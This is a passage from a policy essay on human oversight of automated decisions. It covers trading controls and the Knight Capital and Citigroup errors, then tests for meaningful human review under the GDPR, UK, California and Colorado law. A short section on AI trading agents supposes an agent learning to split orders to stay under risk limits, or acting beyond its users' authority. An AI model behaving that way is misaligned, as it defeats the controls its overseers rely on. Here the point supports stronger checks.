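The rule ended this practice by requiring pre-trade controls, automatic checks that block an order exceeding set limits before it reaches the market. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's system must reject orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to customers.

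FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, adds duties for the people who write the software. Its *Market Access Rule* page lists a 2015 notice on supervising trading algorithms and a 2016 notice on registering people who design, develop or significantly modify them. These people and their day-to-day supervisors must pass a securities trader examination to register. Crootof and colleagues had complained that a narrow definition of the loop leaves out engineers, and this rule covers some of them. The requirement gives FINRA authority over the people responsible for the design, although an exam won't prevent coding errors.

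The European Union's equivalent is a technical standard called RTS 6, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU.

| Stage | United States | European Union (RTS 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Design and approval | Designers of trading algorithms register with FINRA | A person chosen by senior management authorizes each deployment or substantial update |
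| Testing | FINRA guidance covers testing; firms must review their controls regularly | Firms test away from live systems, and run stress tests at twice the recent peak volume |
| Limits | Systems reject orders over credit, capital, price or size limits | Systems block orders over price, value, volume and message limits |
| Live monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades | The trader and an independent risk team both monitor, with alerts within five seconds |
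| Shutdown | Rule 15c3-5 doesn't expressly require a kill switch | Firms must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Yearly check | The chief executive certifies that the controls comply | The risk team writes a validation report for senior management to approve |

The EU calls its shutdown requirement "kill functionality". To use it selectively, a firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The kill function can't undo completed trades, so it limits a loss only from the moment someone uses it.

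The same is true of live monitoring. In the SEC's example, the faulty algorithm could place 5,000 orders worth $30 million in the five seconds before an alert has to appear, and somebody would then have to read the alert and decide what to do. RTS 6 also requires a control that works without anyone reacting. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable the algorithm until a designated employee switches it back on. If that employee isn't paying attention, the algorithm stays off, whereas a self-driving test car keeps going when its safety driver looks away.

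### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, about a year after firms first had to comply with the American rule, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

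Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at retail investors. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and Knight intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

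At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending a group of employees emails that named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Staff generally didn't read the emails when they arrived, but this wasn't complacency about an alarm, because Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts or told employees to treat them that way.

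When trading opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it, and kept sending child orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short.

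Senior employees saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. The position was in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the employees' monitoring screen didn't display it, so they had to know it already. The screen also produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff looked for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the failure worse. Bainbridge had warned that people who take over from a failing process must act on very little information.

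### What would have stopped the router

Knight could have contained the error with automatic controls that didn't need anyone to notice it. A check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have shown that far too many were leaving. Another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

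A limit on the firm's total exposure would also have worked, if Knight had connected it to the router. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the router would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. A limit that low might sometimes have stopped trading for harmless reasons, since the account held several kinds of positions. But even a $500 million limit would have stopped the router in under four minutes.

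Knight knew how to build such controls. In one trading group, it already shut down some strategies automatically when losses passed a limit. The router also had a price check, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 that caused the trouble. The check was also designed to catch bad prices, while Power Peg's main fault was that it didn't stop sending orders.

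A second technician might have prevented the episode by comparing the eight servers in the days before August 1. This check would have relied on a person, but one who had plenty of time and could see exactly what was wrong.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC charged the firm rather than the technician, who therefore didn't become a moral crumple zone. The penalty was far smaller than Knight's trading loss. A carmaker may save money when a court blames the driver, but Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent its own errors and still didn't do enough. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

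The annual certification didn't help either. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that the controls actually complied. According to the SEC, the wording was a drafting error, and he believed the controls did comply. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements. Knight's executives had months, compared with about a second per signature for Cigna's doctors, but the compliance review behind their statements had mostly listed existing controls and hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

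### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Knight's limits weren't connected to its trading system. At Citigroup's London brokerage, some limits were connected and others only produced warnings, so a single mistake tested both kinds. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) each investigated.

On May 2, 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

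The trader checked the total in a field that wasn't working. The field normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but a data feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen displayed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among them, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can override. A soft block on the basket's total value might have exposed the mistake, but its message reported only that the value couldn't be found because market data were missing.

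The trader could either cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without scrolling down. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on the order screen | $248 billion |
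| Confirmed by the trader | $196 billion |
| Rejected on reaching the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader canceled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup was also lucky that the trader chose an algorithm that spread sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell within five minutes to just over 4 percent below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

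Two teams should have noticed the error. The one that normally monitored such orders was on scheduled leave and had handed its duties to another desk six minutes before the error. The FCA found that the covering desk didn't escalate any of 284 alerts about large orders. The desk did see the market falling, and it called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the order had been canceled, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

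The trader was the first to find the mistake, when checking a risk screen at 9:07. The trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion, which gains value when share prices rise. The screen instead showed a short position of $800 million, which gains value when they fall. It was mostly in European shares and growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader stopped the sale by canceling the order at 9:10, but automatic controls had already held back more than 90 percent of it.

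The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

### Warnings and hard limits

A hard block on the basket's total size would have prevented the entire sale. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked oversized baskets since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. London had no such block until 11 days after the error. Its existing hard block applied a $2 billion limit to each stock separately, so a very large basket spread across several hundred stocks could pass without triggering it.

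The soft blocks were set much lower, at $50 million for a single stock and $100 million for a basket, and they correctly flagged a problem. They failed because the trader could dismiss hundreds of them with one click. Citigroup had put the approval requests in a single box, whereas approval fatigue usually builds up over many separate requests.

Hard limits have a different weakness, which is that a firm has to set them above the largest order it might want to place, so they can't stop smaller mistakes. A $4 billion block would have let through a $3 billion sale, which is more than 50 times what the trader intended and about twice what Citigroup sold. A soft block can catch these mistakes if the trader has to engage with it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, suggests making traders re-enter an order's details before they override a warning.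 If Citigroup's system had required the trader to enter the basket's value in dollars, the trader would presumably have typed $58 million, and the system could have detected the mismatch.

People also have to keep the limits up to date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved 5 percent after the order arrived. In March 2020 the firm raised the threshold to 15 percent because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5 percent. The people who set these limits had far more time than anyone watching a screen. But London still lacked the block that New York had used for nine years, even though the PRA and the firm's own auditors had been criticizing its trading controls since 2018.

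ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) now distinguishes between the two kinds of control. It followed a review of pre-trade controls that regulators began after the flash crash in Nordic markets on the day of Citigroup's error in 2022. The briefing isn't binding, but it interprets RTS 6, which is. Firms must have hard blocks, and a limit that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as one. Traders also mustn't get around a block by splitting an order into smaller ones. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, a check that Knight's router lacked.

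Under RTS 6, a firm may in exceptional circumstances still submit an order that a hard block has stopped, if its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorizes it. A human then approves the individual order, but only after the computer has stopped it, when the reviewer has time and a specific reason to look.

According to ESMA, the rules also apply if an algorithm chose the price, the quantity or the timing of an order, even when a trader authorizes each one. A firm might otherwise claim to be exempt, because EU law defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention". Software that only suggests a trade is exempt, provided that no algorithm executes the trade. American device law is more lenient towards software that advises a doctor, because the doctor's ability to review the advice can be enough for an exemption.

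The FCA reviewed British firms' algorithmic trading controls and found that most firms understood their obligations but that compliance varied significantly, according to the law firm CMS.

### AI agents that trade

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its yearly guidance in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). That guidance, the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), lists as risks agents acting without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them. DLA Piper (2025) interprets this to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, or adapted quality checks, when firms use generative AI.

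FINRA didn't create new duties. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post by FINRA executive Ruppert, includes "trade execution agents" among the types of agents that firms are beginning to explore. These agents analyze the market, devise strategies and carry out trades with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert points out that existing rules already apply, whatever technology a firm uses.

That position is reasonable for hard limits. A system that rejects orders over $10 million can do so whether a person, a conventional algorithm or an AI agent created them. But the limits mostly concern price, size and quantity, so an agent could stay within all of them while making a long series of bad trades for a client or manipulating a stock's price. An agent trained to complete large orders might also learn to split them to stay under a limit, which would make the cumulative checks that ESMA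 recommends more important.

AI also makes it harder to decide when a person should approve a change. RTS 6 requires someone to authorize each substantial update, which is practical when programmers release a new version every few months. But a model that adjusts itself every day may behave very differently after a year without ever making a single change large enough to need approval. ESMA warns firms about such drift and treats retraining a model as a reason to consider testing it again. It also wants firms to account for AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits, because conventional algorithms often act on these signals without human involvement. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk, so most of this supervision depends on the trading rules.

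### Is trading the better model?

Of the fields considered so far, trading relies least on a person noticing a failure in time. Its rules give people and computers tasks they do well. People decide in advance how much risk to accept, and computers count orders and reject those that would exceed that limit. When a computer wrongly rejects an order, the firm usually loses only some time or a chance to profit.

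This approach only works when a firm can measure the harm and accept some amount of it. A trading firm can calculate how much money it could lose and still survive, then set its limit below that, but a carmaker or a hospital can't choose an acceptable number of deaths and let its software run until it reaches that number. Money also compensates the victims of a trading error much more fully than it compensates a bereaved family. Limits are therefore safer to rely on in trading than in fields where a single error can kill, which makes trading a weaker precedent for those fields.

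The two cases also do not show how well the limits usually work, because the public normally never learns of orders that a hard block stops. ESMA wants firms to record how often their controls trigger. If regulators combined those figures with later checks of which orders were mistakes, they could tell whether firms had set their limits sensibly.

A firm's limits also protect the firm better than they protect everyone else. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, its orders made up more than half of the trading and prices moved by more than 10 percent. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better. The New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six stocks, so most of those gains and losses stood.

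Firms can also cause a crash together while each stays within its own limits. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell more than 5 percent in minutes and then recovered. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, later reported that an investment firm's algorithm had been selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The algorithm was programmed to keep its sales at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' algorithms bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the first algorithm sold faster, although a check on any single order would have found little wrong.

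In this case a market-wide limit helped. The Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. American regulators later introduced price bands that can halt trading in individual stocks. The EU has separate rules for exchanges that also treat five seconds as the longest useful delay for an alert.

But trading halts can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 funds and stocks. Traders struggled to value funds when they couldn't get current prices for the shares those funds held, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

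## Rules on decisions about individuals that depend on whether a human was involved

Europe's algorithmic trading rules can apply even when a trader authorizes every order, but some of the strongest safeguards in data protection law often apply only when no human took part in the decision. A company that uses software to decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit can then avoid those safeguards by involving a person in the decision.

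Suppose a lender's software handles 100,000 loan applications a year, and applicants have a right to challenge decisions that a machine made alone. The lender could try to avoid this safeguard by paying someone to approve each result. At ten seconds per application, the work would take about 280 hours a year, or seven weeks of one employee's time. At 15 minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or the work of about 14 full-time employees. A lender that only wants to avoid the safeguard will choose the ten-second review unless the law treats the two reviews differently. Courts and legislators have tried to establish that distinction over the past few years.

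### Article 22 and the token gesture

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

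A company may let software decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Other articles require it to explain the logic behind such decisions. If a human takes part in the decision from the start, these special protections do not apply, though the rest of the GDPR does.

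The GDPR doesn't define "solely". In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidance that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. In a passage that Green quotes, they wrote that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's regulator similarly advised that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

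In principle, this guidance disqualifies the ten-second review. But it sets no minimum time and doesn't require the reviewer to record what they looked at. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a reviewer opened the file, and an applicant who believes a person made the decision has no reason to invoke Article 22.

### Decisions made before a person sees the case

Even a careful reviewer may see only the cases that software has let through. *Is that your final decision?*, a 2021 article by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, examines decisions that people and machines make in several stages. Suppose an employer's software rejects 900 of 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter interviews the other 100. The employer can truthfully say that a person chooses whom to hire, even though no one reads the 900 rejected applications.

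Binns and Veale found several problems like this. A process may involve enough human judgment overall but automate the outcome for one group of people. An early automated step may also rule out some outcomes before an official sees the case. It is often unclear which step is "the decision". A person made the final hiring choice, but if each rejection counts as a separate decision, software made 900 of them. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find an interpretation that is clear, fair and consistent across realistic systems.

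In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend.

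The Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's calculation of the credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

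The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two companies. It doesn't settle how much influence a score must have on the decision for the article to apply. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly draws strongly on the score, but a bank that gives it equal weight with income and savings might not. Applicants can't easily find out how much weight a bank gives the score.

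### Uber's two reviewers

An appeal court in Amsterdam examined the human reviewers involved in Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal. Uber had deactivated them over suspected fraud, which its software had helped to detect. It said that members of a specialist risk team examined such cases and that at least two had to agree before it deactivated a driver. In March 2021 a lower court had accepted this account and found that the decisions weren't solely automated.

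The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers hadn't been able to discuss the accusations with them. On the evidence it had, the court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

Uber lost this point because it couldn't prove what its reviewers had done, so the ruling doesn't show that they did nothing. The burden of proof should fall on Uber because only it has the records. The court was also right not to accept the number of reviewers as enough, since a second reviewer who reads the same fraud report may repeat the first one's mistake. For example, a driver might have explained that a closed road caused a suspicious detour, which neither reviewer could have learned from the report.

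### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

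The test is now part of the law itself, but the new articles also allow more automation. Companies no longer need to fit most solely automated decisions into one of the three exceptions. The tighter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires companies to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

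Letting a lender automate openly, provided it explains its decisions and hears appeals, could weaken its incentive to add a token human reviewer. But the lender can still avoid the cost of those appeals if its reviewers' involvement counts as meaningful.

Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation when human involvement is, or is not, meaningful. Ministers could use this power to exclude reviews in which nobody opened the file. They could also deem a weak form of review sufficient, much as the Vienna road convention deems a driverless car to meet the requirement for a driver.

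In a September 2026 report, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, as quoted in Digital Society & Policy's *Human rights in the loop* (2026). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that the system's output hasn't simply shaped. This aim is sensible but demanding, since the clinicians who classified heart sounds formed their own view first and still often abandoned it when the AI disagreed. The committee's recommendations don't bind the government. Digital Society & Policy adds that reviewers need permission to act on their judgment and the practical power to do so in the time available, a condition that is easier to check.

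### California's corroborating human

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, sets a different trigger for decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and employers must comply from July 1, 2027. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. Unlike under Article 22, adding that person doesn't free the employer from its other duties. It must still tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and describe the worker's own data on request.

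If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the statute bars the employer from using it for the decision. But the statute allows the reviewer to corroborate the output with the same data the system used to produce it. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner breaks and the system records two idle hours. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find the same two idle hours and confirm the mistake. The statute also lists better evidence, including personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews, but an employer doesn't have to use any of it.

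SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares the new law with a dispute at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system automatically generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon later denied that it fired people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. About 300 full-time workers at the site lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. Whether the power to override protected anyone depends on how often supervisors examined a case, which Amazon didn't say in its statement.

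SB 947 handles this uncertainty fairly well. Once someone shows that an automated system was used to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. But the statute doesn't define "primarily", so an employer may still argue that the output was one factor among several. If that argument succeeds, the employer owes the worker no corroboration or notice.

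Enforcement is also limited. The penalty is $500 per violation, and SmarterArticles cites law professor Robin Feldman's view that only the government, not workers, can enforce the law. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, complaining that its notice requirements were unfocused. SB 947 requires employers to tell workers about the system only after making the decision.

California's privacy regulator has separate rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027, and work more like Article 22. They apply when a business uses software to make significant decisions without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A business that meets all three requirements is exempt from the rules. Otherwise, it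 must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies based on how much a machine influenced a decision, whether or not a human made it. It covers significant decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. The automated output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise changing how someone makes the decision. This wording covers the software that rejected 900 applicants before the recruiter saw the list, and this kind of early screening concerned Binns and Veale.

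Companies could still argue that a particular score hadn't influenced their staff, so the state's attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that presume it did. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules' main example, in which a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews the candidates and also sees an AI score for each one. Because the manager saw the score while deciding, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision.

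The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the manager independently reviewed substantial information other than the score. It can also show that the manager had enough time and authority to conduct an independent review, and the expertise to understand the material. An employer whose manager simply picks the highest-ranked candidate and reads nothing more has no such evidence. The Amsterdam court asked similar questions about Uber's reviewers, but employers in Colorado know the questions in advance and can keep records.

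In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two versions. One listed another kind of evidence, a judgment that the decision-maker had recorded before the output became available. Such a record would show that the person had their own view, but it wouldn't show that they kept to it unless the employer also recorded the final decision.

If the presumption stands and the decision goes against someone, the employer must explain the software's role within 30 days. A rejected applicant can then ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days without AI assistance, according to Staney. The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". These requirements are unusually precise, but people who defer to a machine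 often don't realize they are doing so, and a reviewer could sincerely but wrongly claim to meet the last one.

The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the new rules set out when a company may decline a request. This exception may matter most to companies that automate the most decisions, because they receive the most requests and can most easily argue that reviewing them all costs too much.

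Business groups wanted a narrower law. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) asked Colorado to presume that the law does not cover general-purpose AI tools if a human keeps full authority over the decision. That would have restored the incentive to add a nominal human, since authority is easy to grant on paper. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the presumption should be narrower and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The request for time is reasonable, because employers have to keep records that few recruiters have ever kept, and the state adopted the rules about six weeks before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

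In practice, companies may get more time. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. Staney reports that as of December 3, 2026, the rules weren't final and a court had paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Rule | What triggers the safeguards | What the human has to do | Status in December 2026 |
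|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision that is "solely" automated | Consider all relevant data, with authority and competence to change the decision | In force since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No "meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision | Not defined, but ministers can specify it | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | A significant decision without human involvement | Interpret the output, analyze it with other information and have authority to change the decision | Effective January 2027 |
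| California SB 947 | An employer relies "primarily" on software to discipline or dismiss someone | Corroborate the output, possibly with the same data | Effective July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 and its rules | The output materially influences a significant decision, which the rules presume if the decision-maker saw it | Review other substantial information independently, with enough time, authority and expertise | Law effective January 2027, enforcement paused |

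### What the EU's AI Act adds

Whether the EU's AI Act requires human oversight depends on what a system is for. The Act classifies certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who can get public benefits. It divides the work of oversight between providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, such as banks and employers, who use them.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them as needed. Deployers must also monitor the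 system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, and it requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, because training and instructions don't prevent the bias. A provider could come close to meeting this requirement by putting a warning on the screen, without changing what any reviewer does. The power to reverse an output is more useful, provided that the deployer gives overseers enough time to use it. Neither article sets a minimum time or requires a test of whether overseers catch errors.

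The final Act kept the 2021 draft's stricter rule that two people must confirm a biometric identification. EU or national law can waive the rule if legislators consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can do the most damage.

A person's role can still take some systems out of the high-risk category. Under Article 6, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk and performs only a limited task, such as preparing a file for an official to assess or improving work a person has already finished. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals. A developer of software that scores job applicants therefore can't avoid the high-risk duties by describing it as an aid to recruiters.

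The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them. Most global companies now have until December 2027, according to *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026). McClune complains that the Act doesn't specify who the overseer is. This is partly unfair, since Article 26 requires the deployer to choose someone and give them authority. But a company could choose someone who already has a full-time job, and Article 26 doesn't limit how many cases that person may handle.

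### What 41 policies assume

All these rules depend on reviewers being able to do the job. In his 2022 survey, Green sorted 41 policies on government algorithms into three groups by what they require of people.

| Approach | Policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Emphasize that a human has discretion | 14 | Canada requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases |
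| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State requires meaningful review of important decisions based on facial recognition |

His first finding was that the evidence doesn't support any of the three types of policy. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because people already make the final decision in courts and child welfare agencies. Giving people discretion doesn't reliably help, because they tend to follow algorithms that are wrong and overrule ones that are right. Policies that require meaningful input at least address the problem that some review is superficial. Under these policies, reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider other information, but none of the policies defines "meaningful" precisely.

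His second finding was that these policies can make a bad algorithm acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether sentencing judges could use COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court acknowledged that the tool was imperfect but allowed it, provided that judges used their discretion. Their discretion became a reason to permit the tool, although the court had no good evidence that judges could tell which scores were wrong.

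Green's argument is strongest against reviewers who see the same information as the software, or less, and weaker against a right to be heard. Twelve of the policies that restrict solely automated decisions let people ask for human intervention afterward. They can then supply information the software never had, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone with the same name. Green replies that this puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. Both points are fair. An appeal can help the person who makes it but do little for others affected by the same error.

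### What an override rate can prove

Poland's employment offices show how hard it is to judge a reviewer from outside. From 2014, a computer used 24 pieces of information about each unemployed person, such as age, education and reasons for being out of work, to assign them one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people with the third profile had very few options. Clerks could change the profile, and according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in 0.58 percent of cases.

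That figure looks like rubber-stamping, but it would also fit a group of excellent clerks supervising excellent software. In the notation used earlier for a reviewer's effect on errors,

override rate = *d* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*),

where *e* is the software's error rate, *d* is the share of errors that reviewers correct and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they reject. If Poland's software misclassified 0.58 percent of people, the clerks could have caught every mistake. If it misclassified 5 percent, they caught at most about 12 percent of the mistakes, and if it misclassified 30 percent, at most 2 percent. Without an independent estimate of the error rate, nobody can tell these situations apart.

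Such an estimate is hard to make because there may be no agreed answer about how much help an unemployed person needs. A clerk might also affect the profile earlier, by how they asked a question or recorded the answer, and this wouldn't count as an override.

Other evidence makes rubber-stamping the more likely explanation. Researchers who studied the Polish profiling system, which Poland abolished in 2019, reported that clerks lacked time to consider the profiles, feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed one, and regarded the computer as objective. These reasons would discourage a clerk from changing even a clearly wrong profile. Similarly, Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial is better evidence of rubber-stamping than the number of denials its doctors signed.

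A better test is whether reviewers override wrong outputs more often than right ones. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use a score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault once made the tool show incorrect scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They evidently used other information they had about the families. This is one of the better results for human review in government, and Green acknowledges it as an exception to most of his evidence.

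A high override rate can be a sign of bias. After Kentucky began giving judges risk-based recommendations about bail, the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar risk score. Colorado's rules let an employer cite a decision that contradicts the software as evidence to rebut the presumption. A biased override would count as much as a justified one, so an employer that cited an override would also need to show why its manager disagreed with the software.

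## Proposals for making required oversight work

Colorado's rules call for evidence from employers that a reviewer had the time, authority and expertise to disagree with the software. Such evidence can show that the reviewer looked at a case, but not that the review caught any mistakes. Some proposals to address this would require designers to make the machine suit the person supervising it. Others would require an agency to prove that supervision works before it adopts the machine. Still others would test supervisors with known errors or change who pays when supervision fails.

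### Designing the job along with the machine

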